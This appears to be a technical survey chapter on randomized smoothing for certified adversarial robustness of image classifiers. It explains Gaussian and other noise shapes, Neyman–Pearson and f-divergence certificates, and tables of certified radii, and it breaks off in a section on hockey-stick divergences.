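# Randomized smoothing with arbitrary noise: robustness certificates and the choice of noise shape

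## Smoothed classifiers, certified radii and the role of the noise

Randomized smoothing makes any existing classifier's answers provably stable under small changes to its input. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common class. A small change to the input can shift this majority only by a limited amount, so the size of the majority can be used to calculate a distance within which the answer cannot change. The best-known version, from 2019, uses Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random value from a bell curve to each number in the input. Much of the research since then has studied which guarantees other kinds of noise give.

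### Adversarial perturbations and their size

Image classifiers that reach high accuracy on ordinary photographs still give wrong answers when an attacker deliberately alters the input, often too slightly for a person to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Researchers have studied this weakness for more than a decade without removing it, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) still starts from the premise that modern classifiers are sensitive to small input changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts how stronger attacks defeated many earlier defences. A certified defence is meant to prevent this by providing a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

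"Size" needs a definition. To a classifier, a colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel, which researchers usually rescale from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. Three measures of a change to that list are common. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. An ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ adversary is an attacker with a limit on the corresponding measure. To give a sense of scale, Cohen and colleagues list four changes with an ℓ2 norm of about 1. The other two norms of the same changes are very different:

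| Change (on the 0–255 scale) | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 number by 255 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 numbers by 80 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 100 numbers by 25 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 numbers by 8 | 31 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

With a budget of 1, an ℓ2 adversary can make any of these changes, but an ℓ1 adversary can make only the first. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 8/255 can make only the last, but to every number in the image at once. A guarantee against one kind of adversary therefore gives only a weak guarantee against another.

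### The smoothed classifier

Call the existing classifier f, the base classifier. It is usually a neural network, but it can be any function from inputs to classes. Let q be the smoothing distribution, the probability distribution of the noise, and let δ be a random draw from it. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often on noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P( f(x + δ) = c ), with δ drawn from q.

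The letter ρ (rho) stands for the probability of that winning class.

Suppose that f returns "ship" on 80% of the noisy copies of a 32-by-32-pixel photograph of a ship, "airplane" on 15% and something else on the rest. Then g returns "ship", with ρ = 0.8. An attacker who adds a perturbation v to the photograph shifts every noisy copy by v. If v is small compared with the spread of the noise, the shifted distribution overlaps heavily with the original, and f, however erratic, gives the same answers on the images in the overlap. This limits how far ρ can drop, and g still returns "ship" as long as ρ stays above 1/2.

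The noise in this scheme is far larger than the attack. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each of the photograph's 3,072 numbers, a typical noise vector has a Euclidean length of about 28, while the certifiable perturbations have lengths below 2. Cohen and colleagues describe the large random changes as drowning out the small malicious ones.

Smoothing's main attraction is that the argument does not depend on how f works inside. Verification methods that trace possible input changes through a network layer by layer need access to the network and restrict its design. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had shown to be feasible on full-size ImageNet photographs.

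The guarantee holds for every f, but it is of little use if f cannot recognise noisy images. In high dimension, Gaussian noise is almost never close to zero, so a network trained only on clean photographs has had practically no training on images like those it must classify. The usual remedy is to add noise to the training images as well. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) found in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that, without this step, certified performance degrades sharply on both of the field's standard datasets.

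### Estimating ρ

Nobody can compute ρ exactly when f is a neural network, because that would mean integrating the network's output over a space of thousands of dimensions. One has to sample. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues became the standard:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the input and take the class that f returns most often as the candidate.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the number k on which f returns the candidate.
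3. Turn k into a lower confidence bound on ρ, with failure probability α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because a class that came first partly by luck would otherwise carry the luck into its own bound.

The third step usually uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, a lower confidence bound on the success probability in a series of yes-or-no trials. It is the smallest p (strictly, the infimum) for which k or more successes in n trials have a probability above α. If f returns "ship" on 80,000 of 100,000 copies, the bound is about 0.796, just below the observed share. With 80 of 100 copies, it would be about 0.65. Under Gaussian noise, where the radius is σ times the standard normal quantile of ρ, the smaller sample would roughly halve the certified radius, from 0.41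 to 0.20 at σ = 0.5.

Even if all n copies are classified as "ship", the bound is α^(1/n), which is below 1. For the standard settings it is 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ under Gaussian noise. Plots of certified performance for a single Gaussian noise level therefore fall to zero at that radius, even where g is actually robust at larger distances.

The guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty only because it relies on sampling. The calculation of the radius from ρ is exact, but the 100,000 draws may by chance return the candidate too often, putting the lower bound above the true ρ and making the radius too large. For each input, the probability of this is at most α, one in a thousand. The expected number of such errors over a test set of 10,000 images is therefore at most ten, and Cohen and colleagues found that correcting for them made a negligible difference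 to their ImageNet results.

The guarantee is also for g, the ideal majority vote, not for the sampled version that users run. An attacker who pushes the vote close to an even split can make the sampled version abstain often, even inside the certified radius.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph with a hundred thousand runs of the model took 110 seconds in 2019. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows that many of these runs are avoidable if the question is only whether an input is robust at one chosen radius. One can then check the results as they come in and stop when they suffice, with a statistical guarantee that accounts for the repeated checking. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this took between about 500 and 2,200 runs per input on average, depending on the radius. Voráček also proved that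 the Clopper–Pearson bound is more conservative than necessary and gave a randomized version that is optimal. Zargarbashi and colleagues certify with a single run of the model, but their guarantee is weaker because the error rate holds on average over future inputs, not for each input separately.

Nearly all of this work estimates only the winner's probability, although the runner-up's would also help show that "ship" stays ahead. The standard procedure assumes the worst case, in which all remaining probability, 1 − ρ, belongs to a single rival. This saves a second confidence bound, and Cohen and colleagues observed that the remaining votes do tend to go to one class. However, the procedure must abstain whenever ρ is 1/2 or less, even if the winner has 45% and no rival has more than 10%. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a radius computed from both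 probabilities can still be positive in such cases, and the difference matters most when the noise is wide and the votes scatter.

### Certified radius and certified accuracy

A certified radius is a distance, in a stated norm, within which no perturbation can change the prediction of g. It is a lower bound on the true robustness, so if the procedure returns 0.4, g may well be stable out to 1.0. Similarly, an abstention does not imply that an attack exists.

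A certified radius also doesn't show whether the predicted class is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest change of class. A photograph that an attacker has already altered can therefore receive a certificate for the wrong class. Their extreme example is a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input, which is useless even though every input receives a certificate.

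For this reason, researchers report certified accuracy, which at radius r is the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions and wrong answers both count as failures. At r = 0, certified accuracy is the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier, and it never rises as r grows.

Some papers average the certified radii over the test set instead. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. For example, a classifier that always returns "ship" is right on every ship, and its certified radius there grows without limit as the noise widens. Certified accuracy at a stated radius would reveal that the same classifier fails on everything else.

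Most of the scores come from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and each photograph is 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 input numbers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and each photograph has 150,528 input numbers at the usual crop of 224 × 224 pixels. Cohen and colleagues tested all of CIFAR-10's test images but only 500 from ImageNet, because certification is slow. With 500 images, the sampling error alone is about two percentage points, so small differences between ImageNet scores deserve little weight.

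### Why more noise is not always better

Wider noise makes the smoothed classifier's vote more stable, because a given perturbation shifts the noise distribution by a smaller fraction of its width, but it also hides the features that distinguish a ship from an airplane. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) points out that under an arbitrarily wide distribution the smoothed classifier is roughly constant, which makes it very robust but useless. Every result on smoothing noise has to be read with this trade-off in mind.

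The CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues show it in numbers. Each row is a separate network, trained and smoothed with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the entries are certified accuracies in percent at the given ℓ2 radius:

| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
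| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

Better training has since raised these scores, but the pattern is typical. No single σ is best at every radius. Raising σ from 0.12 to 1.00 lowers ordinary accuracy by 36 points but lets the classifier certify distances that are out of reach at the lower setting. The zeros at the upper right come from the sampling cap of about 3.8σ.

Beyond a certain level, more noise shrinks the certified radius. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) considers a point inside a region that f assigns to one class. As σ grows, the certified radius at that point first increases, then falls to zero as more of the noise lands outside the region and the class loses its majority.

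Higher-resolution images stay legible under more noise. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise, because the noise partly cancels. A photograph with twice the width and height can therefore have twice the σ and remain equally legible, and Cohen and colleagues proved that the certified ℓ2 radius doubles as well.

### Comparing noises of different shape

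A comparison between noises has to respect the same tension, since any noise looks stable if one makes it wide enough. Each family of distributions has its own scale parameter λ, and equal λ means little. Uniform noise between −λ and λ has a root-mean-square size of about 0.58λ per coordinate. For Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, the figure is about 1.41λ, more than twice as large. Yang and colleagues put all noises on one footing by defining

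σ² = E[ ‖δ‖₂² / d ],

where d is the number of input coordinates. So σ is the root-mean-square size of the noise per coordinate, and for Gaussian noise it is the familiar standard deviation. They trained networks for every noise over the same range of σ and then took, at each radius, the best certified accuracy that the noise reached at any σ in the range. Equal σ is a convention for matching the amount of disturbance. Two noises with the same σ may still differ in how hard they make an image to recognise, which is why the comparison also needs trained networks and test scores.

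At the end of their 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues suspected that noises other than the Gaussian would give similarly natural guarantees for norms other than ℓ2. Following this up means determining how large a perturbation one can certify with a given noise q and measured ρ, and which q gives the largest certified radii against a given adversary before the image becomes unreadable.

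## The Neyman–Pearson certificate, 2018–2019

The largest perturbation a given ρ can withstand depends on how the distribution of noise around the original input compares with the same distribution shifted by the attack. The first bounds used general-purpose inequalities for such pairs of distributions and certified a smaller radius than necessary. In 2019, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from classical statistics gave the exact radius for Gaussian noise and, in principle, for any other noise.

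### Two loose bounds

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, borrowed from the theory of private databases. A randomized computation is differentially private if a change to one record barely alters the probability of any outcome. Formally, if P and P′ are the probabilities of the same outcome before and after the change, then

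P ≤ e^β P′ + γ

for small constants β and γ. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Wide enough Gaussian or Laplace noise makes the classifier's output private with respect to perturbations of a chosen size, so no class can gain or lose much probability. The winner provably stays ahead if its probability exceeds e^(2β) times the runner-up's, plus (1 + e^β)γ. With this argument they produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet.

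The bound is loose because it limits each class's probability separately and ignores that the probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose there are two classes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and γ is zero. The condition then holds only while e^β is below 2, because at a factor of 2 the separate limits allow the winner to fall to 0.4 and the rival to rise to 0.4. But when the rival has 0.4, the winner still has 0.6. The rival would need a factor of 2.5 to reach 0.5 and tie.

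Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, improved the bound with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For distributions P and Q and an order a > 1, it is

D_a(P‖Q) = log( E_Q[ (P/Q)^a ] ) / (a − 1).

They calculated how much the votes before and after an attack must diverge for a different class to win. Running f on the noisy images cannot increase the divergence between them, which for Gaussian noise and an attack v is a‖v‖₂²/(2σ²). If this value is below the required divergence, the attack cannot change the winning class, and a can be chosen to give the largest radius. The resulting bound improved on the privacy bound, but Cohen and colleagues showed that g is always more robust than either bound indicates.

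### The search for the worst base classifier

Cohen and colleagues dropped the general inequalities and looked for the worst case directly. Among all base classifiers that return the winning class with probability ρ under the original noise, the worst case is the one that returns it least often after the shift. If that classifier still returns the winning class more than half the time, so do all the others, including the network being certified.

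To write this down, call any answer other than the winning class an error, and let U be the set of noise vectors z for which f(x + z) is an error. Before the attack, the probability of an error is q(U) = 1 − ρ. After an attack v, it is the probability that δ + v lands in U, which is q(U − v). Nobody knows U for a neural network, but its probability is known, and that limits how bad the shift can be. Yang and colleagues call the limit the growth function:

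G_q(p, v) = the supremum of q(U − v) over all regions U with q(U) = p.

The smoothed classifier keeps its answer against every perturbation in an allowed set B if

G_q(1 − ρ, v) stays below 1/2 for the worst v in B.

This condition holds for any noise and any set of perturbations. It splits certification into a calculation for one fixed shift and a search over shifts. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) call the result of the first step a point-wise certificate and the result of the second a regional certificate.

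### Filling a knapsack

For one fixed shift, a toy case with only four possible noisy images contains the whole idea. Call the four cells A to D. The shift changes their probabilities as follows:

| Cell | Original probability | Shifted probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

The likelihood ratio is the shifted probability divided by the original one. Suppose ρ = 0.9. The worst classifier is then wrong with probability 0.1 before the shift, and its errors fall where the likelihood ratio is highest. Errors in cell A would shrink to a quarter of their original probability after the shift, while errors in cell D would grow fourfold. Cell D has an original probability of exactly 0.1, so the worst classifier is wrong on all of D and nowhere else. Its error after the shift is 0.4. Since this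 is below 1/2, the smoothed classifier's answer provably stays the same.

With ρ = 0.8, the budget is 0.2. Cell D uses 0.1 and adds 0.4 to the error after the shift. The remaining 0.1 covers half of C, the next-best cell, and adds 0.15. The worst error is therefore 0.55, which exceeds 1/2, so no certificate is possible. The break-even point is ρ ≈ 0.833, where the budget covers D and a third of C and the error is exactly 1/2.

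This is the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable load into a bag with a weight limit and may cut items into pieces. The best strategy is to pack the items with the highest value per unit of weight first. Here the weight is the original probability, the value is the shifted probability, and the likelihood ratio is the value per unit of weight. Delattre, Wu and colleagues still use this formulation for text and other discrete data in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026).

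Cutting an item in half means that the classifier is wrong on half of cell C. A deterministic classifier can do this when C is a region containing many images, but when C is a single image, only a classifier that itself answers at random can be wrong there half the time. In the single-image case, the fractional solution is still a valid bound for a deterministic classifier, but it can be slightly pessimistic.

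The worst error never falls as the budget grows, so a lower confidence bound can replace the true ρ. The bound overstates the budget for errors, which can only make the certificate smaller.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

When the noise has a density, the cells shrink to points, and the likelihood ratio at z is q(z − v)/q(z). Filling the knapsack in order of this ratio means taking every point above some threshold t:

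S = { z : q(z − v)/q(z) ≥ t }.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no region with the same original probability as S has a larger shifted probability, so the growth function satisfies G_q(q(S), v) = q(S − v).

The proof is an exchange argument. If another region U has the same original probability as S, then the part of S outside U and the part of U outside S have equal original probability, m. The ratio is at least t throughout the first part, so the shifted probability of that part is at least t·m. The ratio is below t throughout the second part, so its shifted probability is at most t·m. Replacing U by S therefore never lowers the error after the shift. Cohen and colleagues' version of the proof also covers base classifiers that answer at random.

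Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the lemma in 1933 for hypothesis testing, in which a statistician sees one sample and must decide which of two distributions produced it while limiting the rate of false alarms. The best test chooses the second distribution when the sample falls in S. In smoothing, the two distributions are the original and the shifted noise, and the worst-case classifier errs exactly in S, the region a statistician would use to detect the attack.

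For any noise with a density, we can now check a single shift v. We choose t so that q(S) = 1 − ρ, assuming ties in the likelihood ratio don't prevent this, then calculate q(S − v) and compare it with 1/2.

### The Gaussian radius

For Gaussian noise, the recipe leads to a short formula. The normalizing constants of the two densities cancel, and what remains of the likelihood ratio is

q(z − v)/q(z) = exp( v·z/σ² − ‖v‖₂²/(2σ²) ).

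The ratio depends on z only through the inner product v·z, which measures how far z lies in the direction of the attack. Points with a high ratio are those far out in that direction. The worst error region S is therefore a half-space, everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to v, and the worst base classifier is linear.

In a space of thousands of dimensions, this leaves a one-dimensional problem. The component of the noise along v is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. Let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For S to have probability 1 − ρ, its boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(ρ) from the input. The attack moves the centre of the noise towards that boundary by ‖v‖₂, so

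G_q(1 − ρ, v) = Φ( ‖v‖₂/σ − Φ⁻¹(ρ) ).

This is below 1/2 exactly when the expression in brackets is negative, that is, when ‖v‖₂ is smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(ρ).

The error reaches one half when the centre of the noise reaches the boundary. With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, the boundary is 0.42 away. An attack of length 0.3 can raise the error from 20% to at most 40%, and one of length 0.5 can raise it to 56%.

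The radius grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, but slowly. It is 1.28σ at ρ = 0.9, 2.33σ at 0.99 and 3.09σ at 0.999. Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for a lower bound p_A on the winner's probability and an upper bound p_B on that of every other class:

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

The worst classifier then has two flat boundaries perpendicular to v. The runner-up's half-space is on the side the attack pushes towards, and the winner's is on the opposite side. Setting p_B = 1 − p_A merges the two boundaries and gives back the simpler formula.

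### In what sense the radius is tight

A linear classifier whose boundary is that of the half-space in the proof is a valid base classifier, and it returns the winning class with probability exactly ρ. For any perturbation longer than R, one can draw the boundary perpendicular to it, and the smoothed version of that classifier changes its answer. So no method that knows only ρ can certify any perturbation longer than R. Under Gaussian noise, the perturbations that one can certify from ρ form exactly a Euclidean ball of radius R.

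The same result gives the largest ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii that Gaussian noise can certify from ρ alone. An ℓ1 adversary with budget R can put it all into one coordinate and reach the edge of the ℓ2 ball, so the ℓ1 radius is also R. An ℓ∞ adversary with budget r can change each of the d input numbers by r, which moves the input a Euclidean distance of r√d. The certified ℓ∞ radius is therefore R/√d, about 55 times smaller than R on CIFAR-10.

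Tightness in this sense concerns the whole class of base classifiers. For a particular f, the radius can be exact or far too small. If f is linear with two classes, smoothing doesn't change its answers, and R equals the true distance to the boundary for every σ. Cohen and colleagues give an example where the radius is too small. The input is a single number, and the classifier returns one class everywhere except on an interval around zero. Suppose σ = 1 and the interval runs from −0.613 to 0.613. Noise centred on zero lands in the interval 46% of the time, and noise centred anywhere else lands in it less often. So g returns the same class for every input, and no attack of any size can change its answer. Yet ρ at zero is only 0.54, and the certified radius there is 0.1. Adjusting the interval can make this radius arbitrarily small.

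Neural networks fall between these extremes. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier at inputs that it classified correctly and for which it had a certificate. Their attack changed the answer for 17% of these inputs within 1.5 times the certified radius, and for 53% within twice the radius. So for at least half the inputs, the certified radius was within a factor of two of the true robust radius. A stronger attack might have succeeded on more inputs.

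Lee and colleagues measured the gap exactly in a smaller setting. They smoothed a network for black-and-white images of handwritten digits by flipping pixels at random, then checked every possible attack on one or two pixels. The true robust accuracy was 95.4% for one pixel and 92.6% for two, while the certified accuracy was 92.1% and 77.4%. The certificate for two pixels therefore missed about 15 points of robust accuracy. Recovering such losses requires information about f beyond ρ.

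### The same radius from a bound on the slope

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proved the Gaussian radius again by bounding how fast the probability of the most likely class can change as the input moves, which avoids comparing two distant distributions. Among all classifiers for which this probability is p, a half-space has the steepest slope, equal to the standard normal density at Φ⁻¹(p) divided by σ.

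This height is also the derivative of Φ at the same point. If we measure the vote by Φ⁻¹(p) instead of p, the two cancel, and the maximum slope is 1/σ everywhere. Φ⁻¹(p) is therefore a Lipschitz function of the input with constant 1/σ, so a step of length r changes it by at most r/σ. For the winner to lose its majority, Φ⁻¹(p) must fall from Φ⁻¹(ρ) to Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0, which takes a step of length at least σΦ⁻¹(ρ).

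The change of scale makes the argument strong. Salman and colleagues also derive a constant limit on the slope of p itself, but it gives a radius of at most 0.63σ even when the vote is nearly unanimous, because the limit stays the same near 100%, where the vote can only change slowly.

### Noise with ties in the likelihood ratio

Under Gaussian noise, the likelihood ratio takes a continuous range of values, so the threshold t can match any budget. Other noises produce large regions in which the ratio is constant. Lee and colleagues worked out the certificate for noise with finitely many values of the ratio. They sort the regions by ratio and fill them in order, using only a fraction of the last one, as in the example with four cells. Once the probabilities of the regions are known, the running time grows linearly with the number of regions.

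In the simple case of uniform noise on a cube, the original and shifted noise occupy two overlapping cubes. In the part that only the shifted cube covers, the original probability is zero, so the worst classifier can be wrong there without lowering ρ. In the overlap the two densities are equal, so errors with total probability 1 − ρ under the original noise have the same probability under the shifted noise. The worst error is the share of the shifted cube outside the original one, plus 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.8, the certificate holds as long as the cubes overlap by more than 70%. Lee and colleagues presented this as a warm-up and judged the certificate inadequate because its ℓ1 radius can never exceed half the width of the cube.

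They mainly studied an ℓ0 adversary, who may change a limited number of input values by any amount. The matching noise leaves each value unchanged with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a random different one. The probability of a noisy image then depends only on how many of its values differ from the input. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on just two counts, the number of values that differ from the original input and the number that differ from the attacked one. For an input with d values, grouping the huge number of possible noisy images by these counts gives at most (d + 1)² regions, and a counting formula gives the size of each.

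Lee and colleagues calculated with exact large integers because the probabilities are too small for standard floating-point numbers and rounding errors would invalidate the proof. For ImageNet-sized inputs, this took about four days for each noise setting and each number of changed values, but the resulting table can be reused for any model with inputs of that size.

On black-and-white images, adding Gaussian noise to a pixel and rounding the result to black or white is equivalent to flipping the pixel at random. A classifier smoothed this way can therefore be certified with either the Gaussian formula or the formula for random flips. In the same work, Lee and colleagues obtained an average radius of 1.8 pixels from the Gaussian formula and 3.5 from the random-flip formula for the same network. The Gaussian radius is smaller because it must also hold for base classifiers that use the exact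 noisy values, which are no longer available after rounding.

Under Laplace noise, the likelihood ratio has ties but also takes a continuous range of values. The density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/λ), so the ratio is exp((‖z‖₁ − ‖z − v‖₁)/λ), which is at most exp(‖v‖₁/λ). When the attack changes a single coordinate, the ratio equals this maximum on the entire half-space beyond v, so all error regions of probability 1 − ρ within that half-space are equally bad. The error can therefore grow from 1 − ρ to at most (1 − ρ)·exp(‖v‖₁/λ), and the ℓ1 radius is λ·log(1/(2(1 − ρ))). Yang and colleagues credit the growth function for Laplace noise to Teng and colleagues (2019). Li and colleagues had reached the same radius by letting the order of the Rényi divergence go to infinity, and they cite a proof that the radius is tight for two classes.

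### Two obstacles for arbitrary noise

The lemma identifies the worst error region for any noise, but a certificate also needs the region's probability before and after the shift. For Gaussian noise, the region's boundary is flat, which reduces the calculation to one dimension. Most other noise distributions don't allow this simplification. If the density falls off exponentially with Euclidean length, for example, the likelihood ratio at z depends on the difference between z's distances to the centres of the original and shifted noise. The region's boundary is then a hyperboloid, a curved surface in a space of thousands of dimensions. Yang and colleagues say this geometry makes the growth function hard to compute for general distributions.

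The other obstacle is finding the worst shift. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the attack's Euclidean length matters, and the longest allowed attack is the worst. Direction also matters under uniform noise between −1 and 1 on each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 input numbers. The noisy versions of the original and attacked inputs then fill two cubes, which overlap by 95% if an attack of Euclidean length 0.1 changes a single number, but by only about 6% if the same length is spread evenly over all the numbers. For an ℓ1 adversary, the most damaging attack instead puts the whole budget on one number. Calculating the growth function along one direction gives only an upper limit on the certified radius. A guarantee also requires a proof that no other allowed direction is worse.

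## Bounds from f-divergences, 2019–2020

Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, avoided the curved error regions that the Neyman–Pearson lemma produces for most noises. They used standard statistical distances to bound how far an attack can move the noise distribution, then certified against every distribution within those bounds, including many that no attack can produce. The calculation has only three unknowns, whatever the size of the image, but with most distances the certified radius is smaller than the tight one.

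### The two steps

The distances are f-divergences. Each one averages a function of the likelihood ratio between two distributions P and Q:

D_h(P‖Q) = E_Q[ h(P/Q) ].

The "f" in the name is this function, written h here because f already stands for the base classifier. It must be convex, with h(1) = 0, so the divergence is never negative and is zero when P and Q are the same. Choosing h(u) = u log u gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and choosing h(u) = ½|u − 1| gives the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event.

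The first step is to choose one or more functions h and, for each, bound the divergence between the shifted and the original noise by a value τ_h that holds for every allowed attack. Under Gaussian noise, the KL divergence for an attack v is ‖v‖₂²/(2σ²), so the bound against an ℓ2 adversary with budget r is r²/(2σ²).

The second step is to find the worst class probabilities that these bounds permit. As before, p_A is a lower bound on the winner's probability and p_B an upper bound on that of any rival. Let θ = (p_A, p_B, 1 − p_A − p_B), where the third entry covers all other classes, and let ζ = (ζ_A, ζ_B, ζ_C) be the unknown probabilities after the attack. The convex programme is:

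minimize ζ_A − ζ_B

subject to ζ_A + ζ_B + ζ_C = 1, with no entry negative, and D_h(ζ‖θ) ≤ τ_h for each chosen h.

If the minimum is zero or more, no other class can overtake the top class. To find the certified radius, one repeats the calculation for different attack budgets and keeps the largest that passes.

### Why the certificate is sound

The class probabilities ζ after a real attack always satisfy the constraints. By the first step, the attack changes the noise distribution by a divergence of at most τ_h. The base classifier then maps noisy images to class labels, which cannot increase an f-divergence because merging many images into one label can only reduce the difference between the two distributions, never add to it. So if the winning class stays ahead for every candidate ζ in the programme, it stays ahead under the real attack.

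Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, restate the theorem of Dvijotham and colleagues as an equivalence over the enlarged set of distributions. If the minimum is negative, some base classifier consistent with p_A and p_B fails under some distribution within the bounds. One can construct such a distribution by keeping the shape of the noise within each class's region and rescaling only the region's total probability, from θ to ζ. The divergence between the new noise and the old is then exactly D_h(ζ‖θ). However, the new noise is generally not a shifted copy of the old one, and guarding against such impossible cases makes the radius smaller.

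The four-cell example used earlier for the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows the size of the loss. There, the exact argument certified the shift for any ρ above 0.833. The KL divergence of the shifted probabilities from the original ones is 0.46. With only two outcomes, a tie means ζ = (½, ½), and the KL divergence of this tie from (ρ, 1 − ρ) is −½ log(4ρ(1 − ρ)). The attack cannot reach a tie if this exceeds 0.46, which requires ρ to be above 0.887. The same calculation for other divergences gives:

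| Divergence | h(u) | Value for the shift | Certified if ρ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger | ½(√u − 1)² | 0.11 | 0.906 |
| Total variation | ½\|u − 1\| | 0.40 | 0.900 |
| KL | u log u | 0.46 | 0.887 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 1.21 | 0.870 |
| Hockey-stick, t = 1.5 | max(u − t, 0) | 0.25 | 0.833 |

Only the hockey-stick divergence in the last row matches the exact result.

### Gaussian noise at ρ = 0.9

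For Gaussian noise and two classes, setting the KL divergence of the noise equal to that of a tie gives the radius

R_KL = σ √( −log(4ρ(1 − ρ)) ).

At ρ = 0.9, the product 4ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.36 and R_KL is 1.01σ, about a fifth smaller than the Neyman–Pearson radius of 1.28σ.

The Rényi bound of Li and colleagues fits into the same framework. A Rényi divergence is an increasing function of an f-divergence, though not an f-divergence itself, so a bound on either gives a bound on the other. At ρ = 0.9, the best order is about 1.5, which gives a radius of 1.03σ, barely more than with KL.

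In the two-class case, using all the Rényi orders at once doesn't improve on the best single order, so the certified radius is still 1.03σ. Each constraint only sets a lower bound on the winning class's probability, and the highest of these bounds determines the radius.

The programme also works when no class has a majority. If the top class has probability 45% and no other class has more than 10%, the KL radius is 0.52σ, while the tight two-probability formula gives 0.58σ.

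Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, compared the ℓ2 radii that different divergences give under Gaussian noise. The comparison also includes the older privacy bound of Lecuyer and colleagues. With two slips in the printed formulas corrected, the radii for two classes, in units of σ, are:

| Method | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
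| Differential privacy | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.20 | 0.94 | 1.43 |
| KL or chi-squared | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.80 |
| Rényi, best order | 0.20 | 1.03 | 1.91 |
| Total variation | 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Neyman–Pearson | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 |

The best divergence depends on how confident the base classifier is. Total variation is almost tight near ρ = ½, as Hayes observed, but its radius cannot exceed 1.35σ. It limits only the total probability an attack can move, so a drop from 100% to 50% counts as no harder than one from 75% to 25%. The Rényi divergences account for the ratio by which a small error probability has to grow, so they work better at high ρ. None of the divergences in the table comes close to the tight radius at both ρ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.99.

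The corrections change Hayes's ranking of the divergences. The printed KL formula uses twice the true divergence between Gaussians of standard deviation σ, which shrinks the radius at ρ = 0.9 to 0.71σ, so Hayes ranked KL below chi-squared and, for almost all ρ, below Hellinger. With the correct value and two classes, KL and chi-squared give the same radius at every ρ, and it is larger than Hellinger's. The printed total-variation formula omits a division by two, so at ρ = 0.9 it would give a radius of 2.56σ, twice the largest possible.

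### Hockey-stick divergences and the tight radius

For a constant t, the hockey-stick divergence integrates the part of P that exceeds t times Q:

H_t(P‖Q) = ∫ max(P − tQ, 0).

The hockey-stick divergence is named after the graph of max(u − t, 0), which is flat up to t and then rises in a straight line. For t below 1, the standard definition also subtracts 1 − t from this function, so that identical distributions have a divergence of zero. At t = 1, the divergence is the total variation distance.

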